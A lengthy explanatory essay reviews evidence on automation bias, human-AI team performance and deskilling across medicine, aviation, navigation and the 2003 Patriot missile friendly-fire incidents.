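People also seem to have little sense of when advice has harmed them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy rose overall, most among the weakest students, but while 65 students improved, 26 got worse. Both groups reported being influenced by AI more than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether their answers had improved.

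### Why other studies find less

Some experiments have found much less automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9% of trials.

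The results differ partly because the studies involved different kinds of mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues chose which mammograms would get wrong suggestions, so many were cases that the radiologists would otherwise have rated correctly. A real model tends to fail on hard cases, which the pathologist may also get wrong. So although 12 observations were harmful, pathologists did not necessarily spot the other 108 errors, because they may have been wrong about some of those cases anyway. The mammogram study shows how much bad advice can mislead a competent reader, while the lung trial better shows how much harm one particular model did under its test conditions.

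Motivation may also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies of AI explanations that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing their normal kind of work. An online worker who earns a few cents per answer has a good reason to just click "accept". But paying people to be right doesn't solve everything. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned money. Indifference also can't easily explain the results of radiologists reading mammograms.

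It is also unclear how much of this deference is specific to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the medical advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried. Recent experiments with public officials are scarce, but in Dutch studies that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported in 2023, participants, some of them civil servants, were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. If people defer to advice in general, warning them about AI in particular will have a limited effect.

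### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

If people can spot a system's mistakes, the two together should do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

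The average covers opposite results, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

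Even a good reviewer can make a very accurate system worse. Suppose a program chooses between two answers, so overruling a wrong one always corrects it. A reviewer catches 80% of the program's mistakes and wrongly overrules 5% of its correct answers. If the program is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases, she corrects 240 answers and spoils 35, raising accuracy from 70% to 90.5%. If it is wrong in only 20 cases, she is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but she corrects 16 and spoils 49, and accuracy falls from 98% to 94.7%. To improve on the more accurate program while catching the same share of its mistakes, she would have to overrule fewer than about 1.6% of its correct answers.

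An essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026 argued that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than the two working together, according to Medical Economics. The averages support this, but they count all mistakes equally. If the 16 answers the reviewer corrects would have killed patients, and the 49 she makes wrong each lead to an unnecessary scan, the hospital should keep her.

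Most of those experiments predate the spread of generative AI, which produces text and images. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI and draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is based on only 171 results because most researchers never tested the AI alone. The data may also contain errors, since AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. Even so, the results are much like those of the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

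In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. This is what most people mean by keeping a human in the loop, and it works best when the human is the better judge.

### Explanations that people can check

In 2023, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tests of the popular idea that people would catch more mistakes if systems explained themselves. Only five showed a clear gain, and these were the only five in which the explanation let people verify the answer. One was the maze with its route drawn in. The other four involved answering questions, with explanations such as the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. In three more tests, people who saw explanations outperformed the better of the person and the AI alone, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. In the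 other 21, people who saw explanations did not outperform the better of the two. Most of the explanations in these 24 tests only showed which features had influenced the system, such as a defendant's age and previous arrests.

The theory is persuasive, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew each study's result. The five successful tasks also had definite answers that people could find, unlike predicting reoffending or a share price.

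Later research mostly supports them. Jabbour and colleagues, in a study summarised by *AI Consilium* (2026), found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and that pictures explaining the recommendations did not remove the harm. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested whether seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning about rare blood diseases helped doctors. When the model's answer was biased, seeing the reasoning did not reduce the harm, although the estimates were extremely imprecise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check.

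*AutoAnalysis* seems to contradict this, since people gained more from generative AI when it explained itself. But those gains were relative to people working alone. If the AI is usually right and an explanation makes people agree with it more often, their scores will rise even if they become no better at spotting its mistakes. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which explanations did make doctors accept the diagnoses offered more often, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

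### Over-reliance in reported incidents

Experiments can't show how often over-reliance does harm in ordinary life. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for such harm in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They gave the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents to three language models and counted an incident as over-reliance only if all three agreed. By this measure, 147 incidents (11%) involved over-reliance. In one well-known example of over-reliance, lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up.

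The figure is rough. One of the researchers labelled 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' answers. By the published figures, the researcher and the models each found over-reliance in 37 incidents, but only 26 of these were the same. That is moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models may well have missed more incidents than they wrongly included. The researcher found over-reliance in 11 of the 63 incidents that the models had not flagged, and at that rate the models would have missed about 200 in the whole database. According to the appendix, the sample contained 50 incidents that the models had flagged, but its table shows 37.

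Even a better count would not give a rate, because the database doesn't record the times when someone relied on AI and all went well. It also misses some failures, since people report the incidents that they notice and find newsworthy, and a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may never learn that it was wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues use the labels only to describe trends. They acknowledge that direct evidence of harm from over-reliance on language models is still limited, which they attribute partly to poor methods of measurement. When someone spends an hour drafting a plan with a chatbot, for example, there may be no single moment at which she accepts or rejects its advice.

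### What remedies achieve

Attempts to help people rely on AI more appropriately have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* counted seven studies in which an intervention helped, five in which it did harm and six with no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review tested novices, so the results may not apply well to professionals.

Displaying a system's confidence in each answer could help people focus their checking on the doubtful ones. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. A more elaborate display did better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors who had trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a score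 and traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Using three other language models to produce the score and colour probably explains the result better than the colour scheme does. A system that grades itself will show a green light when it is confidently wrong, but other models may detect the mistake. The doctors may have learned to rely on the light instead of learning to judge the advice. That is fine if the light is accurate, but different models can miss the same mistake, and a green light on a wrong answer might be worse than no light. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

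People who commit to an answer before seeing a system's advice should be harder to mislead. Everett and colleagues tested this with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's opinion and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect differences much below ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

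One reason may be that the doctors also influenced the AI. Doctors who answered first typed their answers into the system, and it tended to agree with them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, and in 3% when the AI did. This makes the AI less useful as a second opinion, and hospitals could avoid it by hiding the doctor's answer from the AI until it has given its own. People should see a good system's advice early, but nobody planted errors in this trial, so deciding first might still protect people from a bad system.

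**Forced delays.** Ibrahim and colleagues suggest slowing people down at important moments, for example with an extra click. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made some participants wait for the AI's recommendation, had others decide before seeing it, and showed it to others only if they asked. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the recommendation and an explanation. People liked the most effective designs least, which would make them hard to sell. There is little evidence for delay by itself, and *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that studies disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias.

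The Pakistani trial shows that doctors can make serious mistakes even after 20 hours of training, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of the most experienced radiologists by 37 points and that of the least experienced by 60. This hints that skill at the task protects people more than knowledge about AI does. If so, a hospital that lets its doctors' skills fade also leaves them less able to catch the machine's mistakes.

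**Dividing the work.** People don't have to catch a system's mistakes on tasks they keep for themselves. In *AutoAnalysis*, human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. The studies differed in many other ways, so this doesn't prove dividing the work caused the improvement. The 2024 analysis also found only three experiments that had fixed the division in advance. The approach is still promising because it requires less human vigilance than the others.

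### A trial that would settle it

Nobody has yet run the experiment that would show whether people can learn to judge a system's reliability case by case, or whether designers can do it for them. It would randomly assign professionals to training, a better display, both or neither, and have them do their normal work with a system that is wrong about as often as real ones are. They would handle some cases without advice, to show how well each person does alone. The training or display would succeed if people rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. The improvement would also have to last for months and extend to kinds of mistake that the training had not covered.

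Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose doctors accept 40% of a system's wrong answers and researchers want to reduce this to 30%. They would need about 350 wrong answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That takes 700 cases per group if they plant errors in half of the cases, but 17,500 if the system is wrong 2% of the time, and more in practice because answers from the same doctor tend to be similar. This helps to explain why researchers plant so many errors, even though people may be much less watchful when errors are rare.

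A screening programme routinely reads that many scans. It could mix in old scans with known diagnoses and pair them with wrong AI suggestions, so that no patient would be at risk. Airports already test staff similarly by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Bengio and colleagues mention a related proposal for "reliance drills", in which organisations would check whether employees rely too much on AI.

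If trained doctors still did better after the researchers removed the display, calibration could be taught. If they lost that advantage without the display, designers could provide calibration, but doctors would then depend on the display as well as on the system. If doctors improved only on cases where they could check the answer, the result would support Fok and Weld. If neither training nor design helped in a trial of this size, hospitals would do better to decide in advance which cases the system may handle than to count on doctors to notice its errors.

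## What happens to skills that people stop using

A faulty system seems less likely to mislead skilled doctors than unskilled ones, so it matters whether doctors stay skilled once the system does part of their work. On the cost-benefit view, losing a skill matters little if it comes back in an afternoon, but a skill that takes five years to rebuild may be worth the effort of maintaining. Defenders of autonomy care more about which skill is lost. Proponents of either view need to know how fast skills fade and whether they return.

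### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where computers were taking over from people who had adjusted valves and temperatures by hand.

Suppose the designers of a chemical plant's reactor think operators are slow and make mistakes, so they automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers didn't know how to automate, mostly watching the controller and taking over if it fails.

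An experienced operator who runs a reactor by hand can bring it to a new temperature smoothly with a few movements. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sets the temperature swinging. Bainbridge points out that after a long time just watching the automatic controls, the expert may be a beginner again. If the temperature swings when he takes over, he will struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged the controls. He also takes over only when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

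The operator's knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often. He doesn't have an up-to-date picture of the reactor either. Operators who controlled plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Operators also can't monitor an automated system well. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can watch for the event instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some employers made operators keep a written log to make them pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

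Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. An operator who has to control a reactor manually twice a week gets practice on the job, but if he is needed only once in five years, his employer has to pay for all of his practice and will probably question the expense. She mentions one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual, which at least gave them some practice.

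She explains why skills should fade, but she did not follow operators for years to measure how quickly this happens. Different skills may also fade at very different rates.

### What airline pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found such a difference among airline pilots. They tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Sometimes the automation flew the aircraft, sometimes the pilots flew by hand with computer steering guidance, and sometimes they had only the raw instrument readings.

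The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight was "flat-out intellectual work", and that the pilots' problems with it worried his team.

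Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks. Some of them apparently used their freed attention to think about matters unrelated to the flight, whereas Whitehead hoped that people would use the attention machines saved them for something important.

Nobody had tested the pilots in this experiment before they began using automated cockpits, and navigating without a map is harder than navigating with one, however much practice a pilot has had. Some of their errors may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task rather than the loss of a skill. The experiment is still a useful warning to airlines that a pilot who handles the aircraft very well may not know its position.

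### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from four Polish clinics that perform colonoscopies, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics installed software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

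*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before clinics installed it with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 examinations after installation. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

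Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference to the result. But researchers did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics performed 1,382 examinations in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones in unrecorded ways. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the colon.

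The fall is harder to interpret because, on days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look helpful in trials partly because it has made doctors worse without it. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rates with and without AI would both be low without AI having harmed anyone's skills. Chance could also explain the difference between 25.3% and 28.4%.

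Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose an ability. They may instead have got used to the software's help and looked less carefully when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused. Inattention would harm patients just as much as lost skill, but retraining would be the wrong remedy for a doctor who still knows how to find an adenoma and has stopped concentrating.

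A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier than counting those that found an adenoma because it doesn't require laboratory analysis.

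| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, appearing while doctors switch between working with and without AI and disappearing once they stop using it.

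A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), casts some doubt on this explanation. It followed a hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. The doctors there also switched between working with and without AI, yet their unaided detection rate did not decline. However, doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a modest loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group conceded that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, population and method to settle the question.

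The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss either. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their rate would have dropped from 28% to about 23%, nearly as much as in Poland. Together, the three studies make a large, lasting loss look unlikely, but a small or temporary one is quite possible.

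Hospitals also have to weigh any loss of skill against what AI adds. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 points. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that a US study of over 334,000 colonoscopies also found gains, whatever the doctor's skill. If AI raises detection by 8.1 points when it is on, and relying on it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, a hospital finds more adenomas overall as long as it uses AI in at least 43% of examinations. But if the doctors in those trials had already become 6 points worse without AI, its true benefit would be only 2.1 points, and the hospital would need to use it in at least 74%. The purpose of finding adenomas is to prevent cancer and deaths from it, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised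 trial has yet shown that AI reduces either.

### A year in radiation oncology

Detection rates don't measure what losing a skill is like for the person losing it. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year with 42 cancer specialists and administrators at a North American hospital system that had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment. They held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat in on 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

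The AI software for planning radiation treatment cut planning time by 15% and produced slightly better plans. But dosimetrists, who work out how to aim radiation at a tumour while sparing the organs around it, began to do less planning by hand. They had normally drawn up three or four plans themselves, but often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. A senior oncologist said that his intuition was "rusting" because he no longer sensed as readily when a plan was wrong. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

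Most of this evidence is self-reported, and people who worry about AI may be quick to notice a decline in their skills. Ehsan and colleagues asked a couple of staff to produce a plan without AI, and it took them longer than it used to, but the exercise was informal and had no baseline measurement. The change in how many plans the dosimetrist tried is better evidence, because the researchers saw it happen. It also shows how she could lose practice without making a mistake that the hospital would record.

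A few participants found their own remedies. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's plan before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. The bet is an especially good idea because it makes people think the case through and takes almost no time. But these were private habits. When someone at a workshop called for regular manual practice, an administrator replied that it would be hard to sell when they were 15% faster with the AI.

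### Losing a skill and never learning it

All these professionals had learned their jobs before AI arrived. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

People often regain a lost skill quickly, as participants did within minutes in van Nimwegen's puzzle experiment, but a surgeon who never learned to operate by hand can't learn to do it that fast.

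In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues divided nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school into three groups for mathematics practice. One group had only its books and notes. Another could use a chatbot based on GPT-4, much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, and teachers had supplied it with solutions and common mistakes.

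During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. Everyone then took an exam without any help. Pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI, but those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower and did not realise they had learned less.

This is stronger evidence than the hospital studies, because random assignment makes it very likely that the chatbot caused the difference. It also shows that design can prevent most of the harm. But pupils who used the tutor did far better during practice and had no clear advantage in the exam, so a school that judged the tutor by the quality of their homework would have greatly overestimated how much they had learned. The experiment covered only a few practice sessions, so it can't show whether pupils who use a chatbot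 for years end up unable to do algebra or just learn it a little later.

An organisation whose staff have lost a skill can become one whose staff never learned it, without anyone noticing. Suppose a hospital has 20 treatment planners who all learned to work by hand, and two of them retire every year. If their replacements only ever use the software, then after five years half the department could still recover the skill with a refresher course. After ten years nobody could, and the hospital would have to find a teacher elsewhere, even if its treatment plans had been excellent throughout.

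### Navigating by the stars

By the mid-2000s, the US Navy had largely stopped teaching its officers celestial navigation, in which a navigator calculates the ship's position from the measured height of the sun or stars above the horizon. The Naval Academy had dropped its demanding course on the subject in 1998. Satellite navigation was far more accurate and took much less work. But the Navy began to worry about attacks on the satellite system, so it brought the training back for ships' navigators in 2011, and the Academy restored a short introduction in 2015.

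The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, because its students needed it to pass the Coast Guard's licensing exam. The requirement must have seemed old-fashioned to many of them, but it preserved a supply of teachers and textbooks, and a skill is much easier to revive when someone nearby still has it.

The Navy had reason to worry, because jamming, which drowns out satellite signals, and spoofing, which replaces them with false ones, have both become common near wars. The International Air Transport Association reported in 2025 that cases of aircraft losing satellite signals had risen by 220% between 2021 and 2024. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah, and maritime analysts suspected that interference had given it a false position.

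A sextant might not have saved the ship. Celestial navigation needs a clear sky and gives a position only to within a mile or so, which is accurate enough in the middle of the Pacific but not for finding a channel between reefs. Near the coast, a crew can do better by comparing the satellite position with radar, depth soundings and what they can see out of the window. When satellite signals may be spoofed, this habit of checking is more valuable than any single method, because a crew that doesn't suspect the position is false has no reason to fetch the sextant.

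In April 2024, interference with satellite signals forced two Finnair flights to turn back from Tartu, in Estonia. The pilots still knew how to fly, but the airport's approach procedures depended on satellite navigation, so they had no approved way to land in poor conditions without it. Finnair suspended the route for about a month until the airport had a backup approach that used radio beacons on the ground.

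### What regulators ask of pilots

Aviation has gone further than most industries in making practice compulsory. After the 2009 crash near Buffalo, Congress ordered better training in how to recover from a stall. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to handle stalls, fly departures and arrivals by hand, and cope with unreliable airspeed readings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies more on encouragement for ordinary flights, and in 2013 it urged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand when their workload was low.

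It is hard to check whether pilots act on encouragement to fly by hand. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots did so. Casner's results also suggest that hours of hand-flying are the wrong thing to count, because a pilot who steers by following the computer's instructions is practising the skills pilots retain best. She gets more out of working out the aircraft's position without the map, or deciding which of two airspeed readings to believe. She could do much of this while the autopilot flies, by predicting what it will do next, much as the oncology staff did.

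Bainbridge noted that a crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but fast and accurate reactions need an expensive, realistic one. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended training people in general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic that employers trained operators to follow instructions and then put them in the control room to provide intelligence.

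### When a second machine is the better fallback

The time available to respond is a good guide to whether people can take over when automation fails. Bainbridge argued that if a failure comes without warning and must be handled in seconds, only a reliable automatic response is adequate. If engineers can't build one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they should not build the plant. When people have several minutes, they can work out what is happening and act. In between, a highly practised operator can make a few rehearsed movements while machines do the rest.

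Some tasks are also impossible for people to do, even slowly. Mobile phone networks use satellite signals to keep time to within about a millionth of a second, and even a well-trained engineer couldn't do that with a watch. The networks need a good clock of their own in case the signals fail.

A second machine is a poor fallback if it fails along with the first. Suppose two navigation systems each fail for one hour in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both will be down for about one hour in a million. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, such as a jammer or a faulty update to software that both systems use, both will be down for about one hour in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Navigating by sextant is slow and requires good weather, but it isn't affected by jammers or faulty updates.

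People are therefore most useful as a fallback when they have time to think, when the failure may be one that nobody planned for, and when any backup machine would share the first one's weaknesses. Preserving their skill doesn't always require keeping everyone in practice. A navy can manage with a few expert navigators on each ship, but an airline needs every crew to be able to handle an emergency, because it can't put its two best pilots on every flight.

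The earlier outage calculation may also have undervalued practice, because it left out the everyday benefit of having doctors who can catch the software's mistakes.

### The missing years

Nobody yet has good measurements of what happens to professionals who use AI for a decade. The Polish study compared two periods of about three months, the oncology study lasted a year, and the Norwegian trial followed only 13 doctors, some of whom did very few examinations after giving up AI. Researchers also know almost nothing about people who have worked with AI since they began training, or how long they would take to learn to work without it.

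Chalkidis and Søgaard think AI researchers have neglected deskilling. For their survey *Brainrot* (2026), they ran a keyword search on the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on the subject. Such a search can miss relevant work, and much of the research appears in medical and psychological journals, but the people who design AI systems mostly publish at AI conferences. Mori told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

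Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in different orders. A trial would need about 3,400 examinations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 25%, and more if some doctors are much better than others. Researchers would also have to test the doctors again months after taking the AI away, and record how quickly any lost skill came back.

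Some of these data will soon be impossible to collect. Once every doctor in a hospital has used AI for years, nobody can measure how well they performed before they had it. A hospital that plans to install such a system next year could test its doctors now.

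## Reliance on automated systems in war

During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. For the previous twelve years, the Army had trained the officers who control the batteries' fire to concentrate on ballistic missiles. According to an Army briefing after the invasion, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills these officers needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

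Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks objects in the air by radar, classifies them by computer and shoots them down with missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the system's performance in Iraq. Patriot's job there was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could use it to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

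### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), gives this sequence:

1. The Tornado's flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them.
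2. The crew sent an electronic challenge known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which friendly aircraft answer automatically. No answer came.
3. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did.
4. The missile hit the Tornado and killed both men on board instantly.

The crew had few ways to find out that the symbol was wrong. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot displays its computers' conclusions as icons, so the crew saw only how the system had classified the aircraft. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and no warning appeared in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The crew could not see the wider air picture either, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States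 and they reached headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

Waiting would probably have helped most, because the British board thought the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

The official accounts stress different causes. US Central Command blamed the failed IFF transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed their rules but counted those rules among the causes, along with training, poor communications and the aircraft's route. It also criticised the computer's criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world when they could have been limited to those Iraq was known to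 have.

The British list is more useful for deciding how far to rely on such a system, because transponders will fail again. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had already performed badly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

### The F/A-18

Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that commanders then had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who led the Army's research into the shootdowns.

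On 2 April, radar interference caused a false ballistic missile track to appear on the screens. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. He did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode and that the first available launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

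According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command instead concluded in its summary that two batteries and the command centre had each mistaken the jet for a missile. They grew more confident as their reports agreed, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the summary did not specify which.

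These accounts conflict over what the officer ordered, and they suggest different remedies. If Hawley is right, a safeguard failed because one man was mistaken about which mode his weapons were in, whereas if Central Command is right, three teams talked one another into the same error. Their agreement was weak evidence, because similar radars and software can make similar mistakes.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, and Central Command said it would not punish anyone.

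### What the Army already knew

An earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), traces both shootdowns to decisions made years before. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and the Army did not teach crews about it. The Army also put inexperienced people in key posts and trained them mostly through rote drills. Success against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War had persuaded users that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

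Hawley had warned of such problems in a 1992 working paper. In 2004 a general asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bainbridge's research on control rooms suggests that crews cannot be kept alert under those conditions.

Patriot's record looks very different depending on what one counts. The Defense Science Board reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight of these engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or one for roughly every 20,000 sorties. But US batteries made only eleven engagements, and two of them (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

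Both figures are correct. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a low error rate means that a large share of warnings are false, as with an alarm for rare faults. The record on anti-radiation missiles is worse, because the only one identified among the eleven was the Tornado, a friendly aircraft.

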